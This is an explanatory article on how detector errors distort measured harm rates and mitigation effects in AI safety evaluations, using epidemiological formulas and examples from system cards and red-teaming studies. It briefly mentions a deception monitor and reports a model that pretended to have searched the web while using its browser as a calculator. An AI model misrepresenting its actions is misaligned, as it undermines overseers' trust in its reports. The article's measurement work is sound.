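# How detector errors distort measured effects in AI safety evaluations

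## What is compared when a safety measure is tested?

AI developers and outside researchers run safety evaluations to estimate how often a language model produces harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon or text that encourages self-harm. Many evaluations also test a safety measure by comparing the number of harmful outputs with and without it. One evaluation can yield thousands of outputs, so software usually does the counting. It misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones, and both errors change how large the safety measure's effect appears to be. Much of the vocabulary for describing these errors comes from epidemiology, where medical tests and diagnosis codes also put people in the wrong category.

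Researchers call a safety measure a mitigation. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or add a filter, which is another model that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. They can also put safety instructions in the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a test of such instructions. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the company's programming interface with no system prompt.

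The basic design is the same for any mitigation. Evaluators send a set of harmful requests to the model without the mitigation, send the same requests to the model with it, and label every output harmful or harmless. Each of the two conditions is called an arm. Both arms need the same requests because models answer some harmful requests far more readily than others. They also need the same labelling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, warns against comparing its scores with those in earlier system cards because policies, graders and datasets have changed.

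*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a filter for Anthropic's Claude models, contains a typical example. Anthropic invited outsiders to try to extract answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then replayed a sample of their prompts against several configurations. The attack success rate was about 16% against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one with it. A filter on requests brought the rate down to 2%, and filters on both requests and answers brought it down to 0.5%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the rate usually gives the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves, and one goal can take many attempts.

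### Four kinds of detector

Testing a safety measure requires a detector, which is any procedure that decides which outputs count as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Of these papers, 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used language models as judges, 14 matched refusal phrases and 13 used human graders. Many papers combined several methods, so the counts add up to more than 76.

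The simplest detector, phrase matching, searches each output for strings such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts the output as harmful if it finds none. The list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 entries, including some very common words such as "never" and "is not". Phrase matching would therefore count a working poison recipe as a refusal if the recipe told the reader never to inhale the fumes. It can also count harmless outputs as harmful. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, and phrase matching counts it as a successful attack.

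A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard was the most common one in the review. The categories in a classifier's training data determine what it treats as harmful, so one with no category for misinformation will tend to label fake news as safe.

When a language model is the judge, evaluators give a general-purpose model written instructions and ask it for a verdict. The instructions range from a one-line request for a harm score between 1 and 5 to a long list of rules. In the elaborate version used in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the evaluators first collected answers from a model without safeguards and turned them into a list of key facts for each question. A judge then scored each new answer by how many of those facts it contained, and an answer counted as a success if it reached half the average score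 of the unguarded answers. The paper acknowledges that this grading had trouble separating harmless background knowledge from usable instructions and may have erred in both directions. OpenAI also uses language models as graders in its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, where the main metric is the share of outputs that do not break the company's content policy.

Human graders can read for context and recognise a joke, but they are slow. Wan and colleagues generated 2,080 outputs, and one author labelled half of them by hand. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of language-model judges, uses 6,442 human-verified samples. At two minutes each, labelling 20,000 outputs would take one person about 670 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. The next version of the model produces new outputs, which also have to be labelled. Some subjects also need specialists. For OpenAI's *Strengthening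 ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, while the automated tests could be rerun on every candidate model.

Evaluators therefore tend to spend human time on checking the detector. They have people carefully judge a limited number of outputs, then compare each judgement with the detector's label. The human judgement is the reference label, and the outputs with both labels form a calibration sample. Medical researchers do the same, and Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, describe such validation studies as "typically expensive and therefore small". Treating the reference label as the truth is also a convention. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI agreed with one another on only 71–77% of responses.

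### How to describe a detector's errors

As a hypothetical example, suppose that each arm has 10,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are harmful without the mitigation and 400 are harmful with it. The true harm rate, p, is therefore 20% without the mitigation (p0) and 4% with it (p1). In both arms, the detector flags 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. It therefore labels the outputs as follows.

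| | Harmful | Harmless | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mitigation: flagged | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Without the mitigation: not flagged | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Without the mitigation: total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| With the mitigation: flagged | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| With the mitigation: not flagged | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| With the mitigation: total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

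Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful outputs that the detector flags. Machine-learning papers often call it recall or the true-positive rate. In the first arm, the detector flags 1,600 of 2,000 harmful outputs, so Se is 0.80. Specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless outputs that the detector does not flag, here 7,600 of 8,000, or 0.95. The false-positive rate (f) is the share of harmless outputs that the detector flags, which is 1 − Sp, or 0.05.

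Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Without the mitigation it is 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. With the mitigation it is 320 of 800, or 40%. The detector is equally good in both arms, but precision falls because the mitigation leaves fewer harmful outputs to find and more harmless ones to flag by mistake. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has it, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Precision measured in one evaluation is therefore a poor guide to precision in another with a different harm rate.

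The measured harm rate (m) is the share of all outputs that the detector flags. Without the mitigation it is 20% (m0), which happens to match the true rate because the detector misses 400 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 400 harmless ones. With the mitigation it is 8% (m1), twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged outputs are harmless.

### Absolute and relative effects

The table shows the common ways to turn two harm rates into one effect, first with the example's true rates and then with its measured rates.

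| Measure | Formula | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | p0 − p1 | 16 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Relative reduction | 1 − p1 / p0 | 80% | 60% |
| Odds ratio | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The detector makes the mitigation look weaker on every measure, but by different amounts. The absolute reduction shrinks by a quarter, while the risk ratio doubles.

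The absolute reduction is the number to use when deciding whether a mitigation's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It gives the number of harmful outputs prevented, here 1,600 for every 10,000 requests like those in the test. Filters also refuse some legitimate requests. The version that outsiders attacked in *Constitutional Classifiers* refused about 44% of all traffic on claude.ai, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports 0.05% for a later system. To weigh harm prevented against requests refused, a developer needs counts of both and needs to know how common harmful requests are in real use.

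The risk ratio and the relative reduction carry the same information, and they are more useful than the difference in percentage points for judging whether an effect will hold in other settings. *NNTs and NNHs* (Root and Smeeth, 2017) gives the example of statins, which lower the risk of events such as heart attacks by about 20% across a wide range of patients. That is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points for someone with a 1% risk over ten years, and 4 points for someone with a 20% risk. The two tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* show a similar pattern. In the test described above, adding both filters to a safety-trained model cut attack success from about 14% to 0.5%, a drop of 13.5 points, or 96%. In the other test, which used different attacks and an improved version of the filters, success fell from 86% to less than 5%, a drop of more than 81 points, or more than 94%.

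Evaluators choose difficult requests on purpose. OpenAI built its main benchmark around conversations that earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that an absolute reduction on such a test applies to ordinary use. A relative reduction might carry over, but that is an assumption. *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, a paper on heart and kidney trials, claims only that relative effects are "often more generalizable".

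A relative reduction does not show how common the problem was to begin with. OpenAI led its announcement on sensitive conversations with such a figure, a 65–80% fall in undesired responses. For one automated test, it gave both rates. Compliant responses to difficult mental-health conversations rose from 27% to 92%, so non-compliant ones fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 65 percentage points, or 89% in relative terms. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials recommend giving relative and absolute measures together, and there is no obvious reason for safety evaluations not to do the same.

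The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number of harmful outputs for each harmless one. Few people find it intuitive, and it is mainly used in statistical models that account for several variables at once, such as the topic and language of a request as well as the mitigation. When harm is rare, it is close to the risk ratio, as *Interpreting Risk and Impact Measures in Nursing Research* notes. It also has the advantage of expressing the same effect whether the analyst counts failures or successes. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity attacks, against 59% for its predecessor. This is a 55% rise in refusals, or a 79% fall in requests without a refusal. The odds ratio is 7.5 for refusal and 0.13 for its absence, and these two numbers are reciprocals.

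### Detector error and sampling error

In the example, the detector has equal errors, meaning its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms. Epidemiologists call this nondifferential misclassification. Errors are unequal, or differential, when either rate differs between the arms, for instance because the mitigation changes the wording of the model's answers in a way that makes the detector less accurate.

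Both kinds of detector error differ from random sampling error, which arises because an evaluation covers only some of the requests that people could make. Chouldechova and colleagues treat sampling variation as a problem of reliability and systematic mismeasurement as a problem of validity. More data improves reliability. In the example, treating the arms as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 13 points around the measured reduction of 12 points. With a million outputs in each arm, the interval would narrow to 11.9 to 12.1. Both intervals exclude the true reduction of 16 points because a larger sample does not correct detector error.

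## How far can a measured harm rate be from the true one?

The gap depends on the detector's two error rates and on how common harm is. In a single arm with a true harm rate of p, the detector correctly flags a share Se·p of all outputs and wrongly flags a share f·(1 − p). The measured harm rate is the sum of the two:

m = Se·p + f·(1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives a more convenient form:

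m = f + (Se − f)·p = f + J·p

J is Youden's J, a common summary of medical test accuracy, usually written as Se + Sp − 1. It equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. In the running example, J is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The formula gives a measured harm rate of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 20% without the mitigation and 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 8% with it, which matches the earlier count.

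The second form is a straight line from f, when no output is harmful, to Se, when every output is. If J is positive, the measured rate cannot fall below the false-positive rate f, except by chance in a finite sample. In the example, a mitigation that eliminated all harm would still leave a measured rate of 5%.

| True harm rate | Measured harm rate | Measured ÷ true | Share of flags that are correct |
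|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | – | 0% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 51 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 5.75 | 14% |
| 4% | 8% | 2 | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 80% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 0.85 | 94% |
| 100% | 80% | 0.80 | 100% |

### Where the two errors cancel

False flags raise the measured rate by f·(1 − p), and missed harm lowers it by (1 − Se)·p. The two are equal when

p = f / (f + 1 − Se)

In the example this is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%, which is also the true rate without the mitigation. The detector overstates harm when the true rate is below this point and understates it when the true rate is above.

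A correct baseline rate therefore doesn't show that a detector is accurate. Suppose human graders find that 20% of the baseline outputs are harmful and the detector also reports 20%. A much worse detector, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, would also report 20% on this baseline, but it would report 12% when the true rate is 4%. A program that ignored the text and flagged a random fifth of all outputs would match the baseline too, and it would keep reporting 20% whatever the mitigation did. To tell these detectors apart, evaluators have to compare the human and automated labels output by output.

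Precision gives another way to find the point where the errors cancel. Correctly flagged outputs make up a share of the total equal to both m × precision and Se × p, so the true rate p is m × precision / Se. The measured rate m is therefore right exactly when precision equals sensitivity, as in the baseline arm, where both are 80%. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, use this relation to adjust estimates of how often attacks get past a model's safeguards. In a real case, described in the think tank AEI's account of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of deception flagged 4.8% of responses from one model and 2.1% from another, with a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. Precision and sensitivity are close enough here for the errors nearly to cancel, but only at the rate of deception at which OpenAI measured the precision. If the monitor's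 error rates stay the same, the errors cannot cancel equally well for both models.

Checking a detector mainly on harmful examples can overstate its precision, because the check contains few chances for a false positive. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, demonstrate this with financial data. Their detector used sudden price moves to identify the times of economic announcements, and they checked its detections against official calendars. On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, no detections could be false because every candidate was a real announcement. On the first Fridays of each month, when most candidates were real, 9.0% of detections were false. On a wider range of business days, when about one candidate in ten was real, 81.7% were false. Someone who averaged the precision from the first two sets would have expected about 95% on the third, where it was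 18%. The detector's false-positive rate was about 36% throughout. A safety team that validates a detector on successful attacks and then runs it on ordinary conversations risks overestimating its precision in the same way.

### Why false positives dominate when harm is rare

Dividing the error by the true rate gives the relative error:

(m − p) / p = f / p − (1 − Se + f)

Missed harm can lower the measured rate by at most a fraction 1 − Se, which is 10% for a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90. The relative error from false positives, f / p, has no such limit and keeps growing as harm becomes rarer, even if the false-positive rate stays the same.

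Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and that the detector flags 90% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million outputs, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, and slightly more than half of all flags are false.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Measured rate | Relative error |
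|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 0.20% | +100% |
| 0.90 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | +90% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 0.15% | +50% |
| 0.90 | 0.05% | 900 | 500 | 0.14% | +40% |
| 0.90 | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 0.10% | 0% |

The detector in the last row gets the rate right because its 100 false positives happen to offset the 100 harmful outputs it misses. If it caught more of the harmful outputs but still made 100 false positives, its estimate would be too high.

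The calculation with 0.1% comes from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a study from the image-sharing platform Pinterest. The company wanted to measure the share of daily views that went to content that broke a given policy. It could not rely on user reports, because people do not report everything they see, or on human review, which was too slow to repeat daily. Its system draws a random sample of content every day, favouring items with many views and high scores from existing safety models, then weights the sample to correct for this selection. A language model labels each item according to a written policy, and the team checks its labels against those of policy experts. Pinterest had run the system for more than a year, typically with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day.

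Since false positives matter most, the team tunes the labelling prompts to reduce them while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. For one policy, Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity on an expert-labelled test set was 18 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its false-positive rate was also 6 points lower. If 1% of views were violations, the lower sensitivity would reduce the measured rate by only 0.18 points, and the lower false-positive rate would reduce it by almost 6. Gemini's false-positive rate must have been at least 6% on that set, so with the same error rates it would report a prevalence of more than 6% when the true prevalence was 1%. Error rates in ordinary content may well differ from those on a test set, so the team also has people check a random part of each daily sample.

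Dobi and colleagues normally publish the measured rate unadjusted. They correct it for the detector's errors when the estimated false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between automated and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. When an alert signals a sudden increase, they relabel the same items and send the flagged items that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting that harm has risen. Many of the false positives are borderline material, so an inflated rate may still reflect something unpleasant for users. Outsiders don't know how large the bias is at Pinterest, because the company keeps the true levels and the detectors' absolute error rates confidential.

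Measuring rare harm also takes very large samples. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs, according to Wang and colleagues. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless output in 100,000, those runs would give a precise estimate of roughly twice the true rate.

### Rates reported from real conversations

AI developers have begun to publish rates from ordinary use, and many are far below 0.1%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Among weekly users, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures describe what users wrote, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful answers from the model. The company warned that small differences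 in measurement could change the numbers significantly, and that finding a useful share of the real cases meant tolerating some false positives. But at a true rate of 0.01%, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 can wrongly flag only about one in 110,000 other messages if nine in ten of its flags are to be correct.

The most detailed figures for models' own answers come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They used GPT-5 Thinking to grade answers in about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations with four successive models. The measured rates of disallowed content ranged from about 0.1 per 100,000 answers, for extremism with the oldest model, to 110 per 100,000, for sexual content with GPT-5.4. According to the paper, OpenAI has validated the graders that produced these rates, but they may be imperfect.

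GPT-5.4's measured rate for unsafe answers about self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000. Because m cannot fall below f, the grader cannot have wrongly flagged more than about 3.7 of every 100,000 harmless answers, apart from sampling error, which is a very low false-positive rate. But this is only an upper limit, and the measured rate alone can't show whether the flags were almost all correct or almost all false.

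Williams and colleagues also tested whether such rates could be predicted. They took earlier conversations, had a new model write the next answer, graded the results and compared the rates with those in real traffic after release. Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is good evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but it does not show that the rates are accurate, because the same grader labeled both sets and any consistent errors would appear in both.

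OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecasts that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, about 10 of those 47 would be false positives. OpenAI treats the estimates mainly as a check for large deteriorations, which seems reasonable.

### What a rate of zero can show

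Sometimes the detector flags nothing at all. If it never raised false alarms, the chance of this in n independent outputs would be (1 − Se·p)ⁿ. False alarms only make a zero less likely. Setting this chance to 5% gives an approximate upper 95% confidence limit on the true harm rate:

p ≤ 3 / (n·Se)

With a perfect detector and 1,000 outputs, the statistical rule of three gives a limit of 0.3%. If the detector catches only one harmful output in five, the limit rises to 1.5%. The detector in the running example flags 5% of harmless outputs, so it should flag about 50 in 1,000 even if none is harmful. If it flags none, it is probably not working properly.

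Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) go further in *Catching One in Five*, claiming that a reported rate of zero cannot bound the true rate at all without independent human data. They audited an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored each conversation, and a separate pass-or-fail gate produced the official verdict. Human reviewers read the full transcripts and the agent's actions. In one batch they identified nine recurring problems, two of which the automated system had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had failed none of the conversations. Zhang, Wang and Lei put the share of problems caught across batches at roughly 18%.

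Most of the missed defects involved several turns of a conversation, such as an item appearing in the cart without an order or a "confirm" that referred to an earlier proposal. The judge often detected them. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. But its scoring form covered only intent, personalisation and brand voice, so it recorded 113 of the 114 as brand-voice problems. These scores did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

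The claim is based on the standard formula for correcting a measured rate, which returns zero or a negative number when the detector flags nothing. This shows only that the formula gives no useful single estimate. We can still calculate an upper limit if we know the sensitivity, as shown above. With no flags in 100 conversations and a sensitivity of 0.20, that limit would be 15%.

However, the sensitivity has to refer to the same unit as the rate, and here it does not. The 18% figure is the share of recurring problems that the system caught, and one problem can affect many conversations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. If the 23 defects had occurred in 23 separate conversations and the gate had caught each with a probability of 0.20, the chance of no flags would have been only 0.6%. Given how the gate worked, its sensitivity to these defects per conversation was probably close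 to zero, in which case the upper limit is useless. Their claim therefore holds for their own gate and for any detector whose sensitivity at the relevant unit is unknown, but not for zeros in general. The audit also covers a single agent, in test conversations that overrepresented difficult situations, so the figure of one in five should not be applied to other judges.

More careful limits can also contain hidden assumptions about sensitivity. Before examining about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of them. Their audit found no new type, but the limit depends on the assumption that the audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times. If the audit recognised only one occurrence in five and needed ten recognised occurrences to identify a new type, the limit would be about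 0.014%. As evidence that the audit works, Williams and colleagues report that it would have caught one earlier misbehaviour, in which a model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

A limit also applies only to the kind of requests the evaluators sampled. In OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts, all four models scored zero for extremism. In real traffic, the measured rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

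The rule of three also applies to the false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of 3,000 outputs that people have confirmed are harmless, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%. That is enough to nearly double the measured harm rate when one output in 1,000 is harmful.

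## How do equal detector errors change the measured effect?

If a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, it will on average make a mitigation look weaker than it is. Statisticians first worked this out for medical surveys. In 1954, Bross noted that the usual significance test for comparing two groups assumes that everyone is in the correct category, and asked what happens when some people are not. One of his examples was a large mental health survey. Psychiatrists can rarely examine every respondent, so researchers build a questionnaire from a subsample of known cases and classify everyone by whether their score passes a cutoff. This may well produce many false positives and false negatives. An automated detector replaces expert judgement in much the same way as the questionnaire does.

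Copeland and colleagues (1977) later studied how such errors change the risk ratio. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites both papers for the distinction between equal and unequal errors and applies it to language models that judge successive versions of coding agents.

### The absolute reduction

The measured harm rate in each arm is f + J·p, so the measured reduction is

m0 − m1 = (f + J·p0) − (f + J·p1) = J·(p0 − p1)

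Both measured rates include the false-positive rate f, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves the true reduction multiplied by Youden's J. In the running example, J is 0.75 and the true reduction is 16 points, so the measured reduction is 0.75 × 16 = 12 points.

We can account for the other 4 points by counting outputs. The mitigation turns 1,600 harmful outputs into harmless ones. The detector flags 1,280 of them (80%) without the mitigation and still flags 80 (5%) with it, so the number of flags falls by 1,200. Of the 400 prevented outputs missing from the measured reduction, 320 are due to missed harm and 80 to false positives. The mitigation doesn't change whether the remaining 8,400 outputs are harmful, and the detector flags 720 of them in each arm.

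Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), took the same formula from a 1956 paper by Rubin and co-workers. They concluded that equal errors cannot exaggerate the difference between two groups, and that if the false-positive and false-negative rates are both below 50%, the group with the higher true rate also has the higher measured rate. A positive J is enough for the second result. They also considered errors in assigning people to groups. If the groups are the same size and every type of error has a rate of 10%, the measured difference is 64% of the true one, compared with 80% if only the disease labels contain errors. The measured effect in a safety evaluation would shrink in a similar way if its software recorded some outputs under the wrong arm.

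Equal detector errors shrink the measured effect on average, but not in every evaluation. *Information bias*, a handbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, warns that random error can still make the measured effect in a single study too large. In the running example, the measured reduction would exceed 16 points in about one in eight evaluations with 200 outputs in each arm, but almost never with 10,000.

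J also has to be measured on the tasks where the mitigation changes the outcome, because some kinds of harm are easier to detect than others. Li considers a judge whose error rates vary between tasks but are the same for both versions of an agent on any given task. Tasks with the same true outcome in both versions then add nothing to the expected difference, so the shrinkage depends on J for the tasks whose outcome changes. Suppose J averages 0.75 over all requests but is only 0.50 for those where the mitigation makes a difference, perhaps because the mitigation mainly prevents subtle harm. A true reduction of 16 points would then be measured as 8 points instead of 12.

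The measured difference can even have the wrong sign if a change prevents harm on some requests and causes it on others. Suppose new safety training prevents harm on 10% of requests, where J is 0.40, and causes harm on another 6%, where J is 0.80. The true harm rate falls by 4 points, but the measured rate rises by 0.8 points. An average J from a calibration sample would not reveal this error.

### The risk ratio

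The false-positive rate does not disappear when we divide one measured rate by the other:

m1 / m0 = (f + J·p1) / (f + J·p0)

The likelihood ratio, Λ, is Se divided by f. It tells us how many times more likely the detector is to flag a harmful output than a harmless one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by f, and using J / f = Λ − 1, gives

m1 / m0 = (1 + (Λ − 1)·p1) / (1 + (Λ − 1)·p0)

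In the running example, Λ is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The measured risk ratio is therefore (1 + 15 × 0.04) / (1 + 15 × 0.20) = 1.6 / 4 = 0.40, twice the true value of 0.20.

For given true rates, the measured risk ratio depends on the detector only through Λ. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.025 also has a Λ of 16. It would report harm rates of 10% and 4%, which again gives a risk ratio of 0.40, but the measured absolute reduction would be only 6 percentage points.

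Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, write the same relationship in a form that separates the bias from the true value:

measured risk ratio = true risk ratio + (1 − true risk ratio) / (1 + (Λ − 1)·p0)

The last term is 0.8 / 4 = 0.20 in the running example. It always moves the risk ratio towards 1, the value that means no effect, and it grows as the baseline harm rate p0 falls. Ii and colleagues, statisticians at the drug company Pfizer, intended the formula for researchers planning studies with insurance records, where diagnosis codes stand in for actual diagnoses.

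They also explain how to estimate Λ without knowing sensitivity or specificity. A flag multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by Λ, so Λ equals the odds of harm among flagged outputs divided by the odds among all outputs. In one of their examples, 80% of flagged people and between 4% and 6% of the whole sample have the disease, so Λ is between about 63 and 96. This method could help safety teams that review only flagged outputs and so can measure precision but not sensitivity, although they would still need to estimate the true harm rate.

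Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014), in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, calculated how equal errors change the measured effect in studies that match people to separate records, such as death registers. In these studies, a wrong match is a false positive and a missed match is a missed case. In their example, the true event rates are 10% and 5%, the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity is 0.95. The measured rates are 13.5% and 9.25%, so a true risk ratio of 2 becomes 1.46. With the same detector, a mitigation that halved harm from 10% to 5% would appear to reduce it by only 31%.

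The measured effect shrinks more when events are rarer. In *Example of Misclassification Bias*, Martin describes a graph from Copeland and colleagues in which the true rates are 5% and 2.5% and the sensitivity is 0.90. Martin reads from the graph that lowering specificity by 5 points could reduce the risk ratio from 2 to 1.2. The formula gives 1.30, a smaller drop that still removes 70% of the excess risk.

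A detector with very high specificity distorts the measured effect much less. In Moore and colleagues' own data on Australian prisoners, record matching had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 99.7%. Prisoners who had been admitted to a psychiatric hospital had 2.03 times the death rate of other prisoners, and correcting for matching errors raised this ratio only to 2.09.

The best detector for measuring an absolute reduction can therefore be the wrong one for a relative reduction. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive the J formula for language-model judges and recommend choosing the judge with the highest J. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order as J. They compare two judges on 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 83 are violations. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, which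 give a J of 0.61. Judge B has a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.92, which give a J of 0.49. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because its J is higher.

However, Judge B has the higher Λ, at about 7.5 against Judge A's 5.2. In the running example, the true reduction is 16 points, or 80%. The measured reduction is 9.8 points, or 37%, with Judge A and 7.9 points, or 45%, with Judge B. Judge A is therefore closer on the absolute reduction and Judge B on the relative reduction, so evaluators have to decide which effect to report before they can say which judge is better.

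### Missed harm and false alarms separately

The table gives the running example's results for a perfect detector, detectors that make only one kind of error, and the detector that makes both.

| Detector | Measured rates | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% and 4% | 16 points | 80% | 0.167 |
| Missed harm only (Se 0.80, Sp 1) | 16% and 3.2% | 12.8 points | 80% | 0.174 |
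| False alarms only (Se 1, Sp 0.95) | 24% and 8.8% | 15.2 points | 63% | 0.306 |
| Both (Se 0.80, Sp 0.95) | 20% and 8% | 12 points | 60% | 0.348 |

Missed harm multiplies both rates by the same number, here 0.80, so the difference between them shrinks by a fifth while their ratio stays the same. False alarms add 4 points to the 20% rate without the mitigation and 4.8 points to the 4% rate with it. Because these additions are nearly equal, they change the difference by only 0.8 points. They change the ratio much more, because they raise the 20% rate by a fifth but more than double the 4% rate.

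Missed harm lowers the measured absolute reduction more than false positives do here, partly because the detector misses 20% of harmful outputs and flags only 5% of harmless ones. Each percentage point of either error lowers the measured absolute reduction by the same amount, since J equals 1 − (1 − Se) − f. A detector that flagged 20% of harmless outputs and missed no harmful ones would also give an absolute reduction of 12.8 points, and its relative reduction would be 36%.

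Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) give an example from a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*. They counted men as having normal erectile function if they scored above a cutoff on a questionnaire, which had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88. By this measure, 48% of men on the drug and 14% of men on the placebo had normal function, a difference of 34 points and a ratio of 3.5. After correction for the errors, the rates were 43% and 2%. The difference rose only to 41 points, but the ratio rose to almost 19.

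The corrected ratio is very uncertain because it depends on an estimated 2.6 men in the placebo group. If the specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.88, the ratio would be about 10. At either specificity, most of the placebo group's apparent successes were probably false positives, which changed the ratio much more than the difference.

### The odds ratio

The odds ratio compares flagged outputs with unflagged ones, so both kinds of error can distort it. We can calculate it from the measured risk ratio:

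measured odds ratio = (m1 / m0) × (1 − m0) / (1 − m1)

In the running example this is 0.40 × 0.80 / 0.92 = 0.348, compared with a true value of 0.167. False alarms cause most of the distortion because harm is fairly uncommon. Without the mitigation, the detector misses 400 harmful outputs, but these are only 5% of the 8,000 unflagged outputs.

When the outcome is common, missed cases matter much more. Cappelleri and Chambers use a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, in which 80% respond to a treatment and 40% respond to a control. The true ratio is 2, the difference is 40 points and the odds ratio is 6. With a specificity of 0.95 and no other error, the measured ratio is 1.88, the difference is 38 points and the odds ratio is 5.7. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and no other error, the ratio stays at 2, but the difference falls to 32 points and the odds ratio falls to 3.8. In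 that case, 160 of the 800 patients who respond to the treatment are missed, and they make up almost half of the 360 counted as non-responders.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measured how often models adopted the Chinese state's framing when describing politically sensitive images. Across four generations of Qwen models, the measured rate rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. Compared with a majority of human experts, the language-model judges tended to miss this framing rather than overreport it. If they missed half of it in each generation and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be 9.6% and 66%. The measured ratio of 6.9 would be correct, but the true difference would be 56 points instead of 28, and the true odds ratio would be 18 instead of 10.

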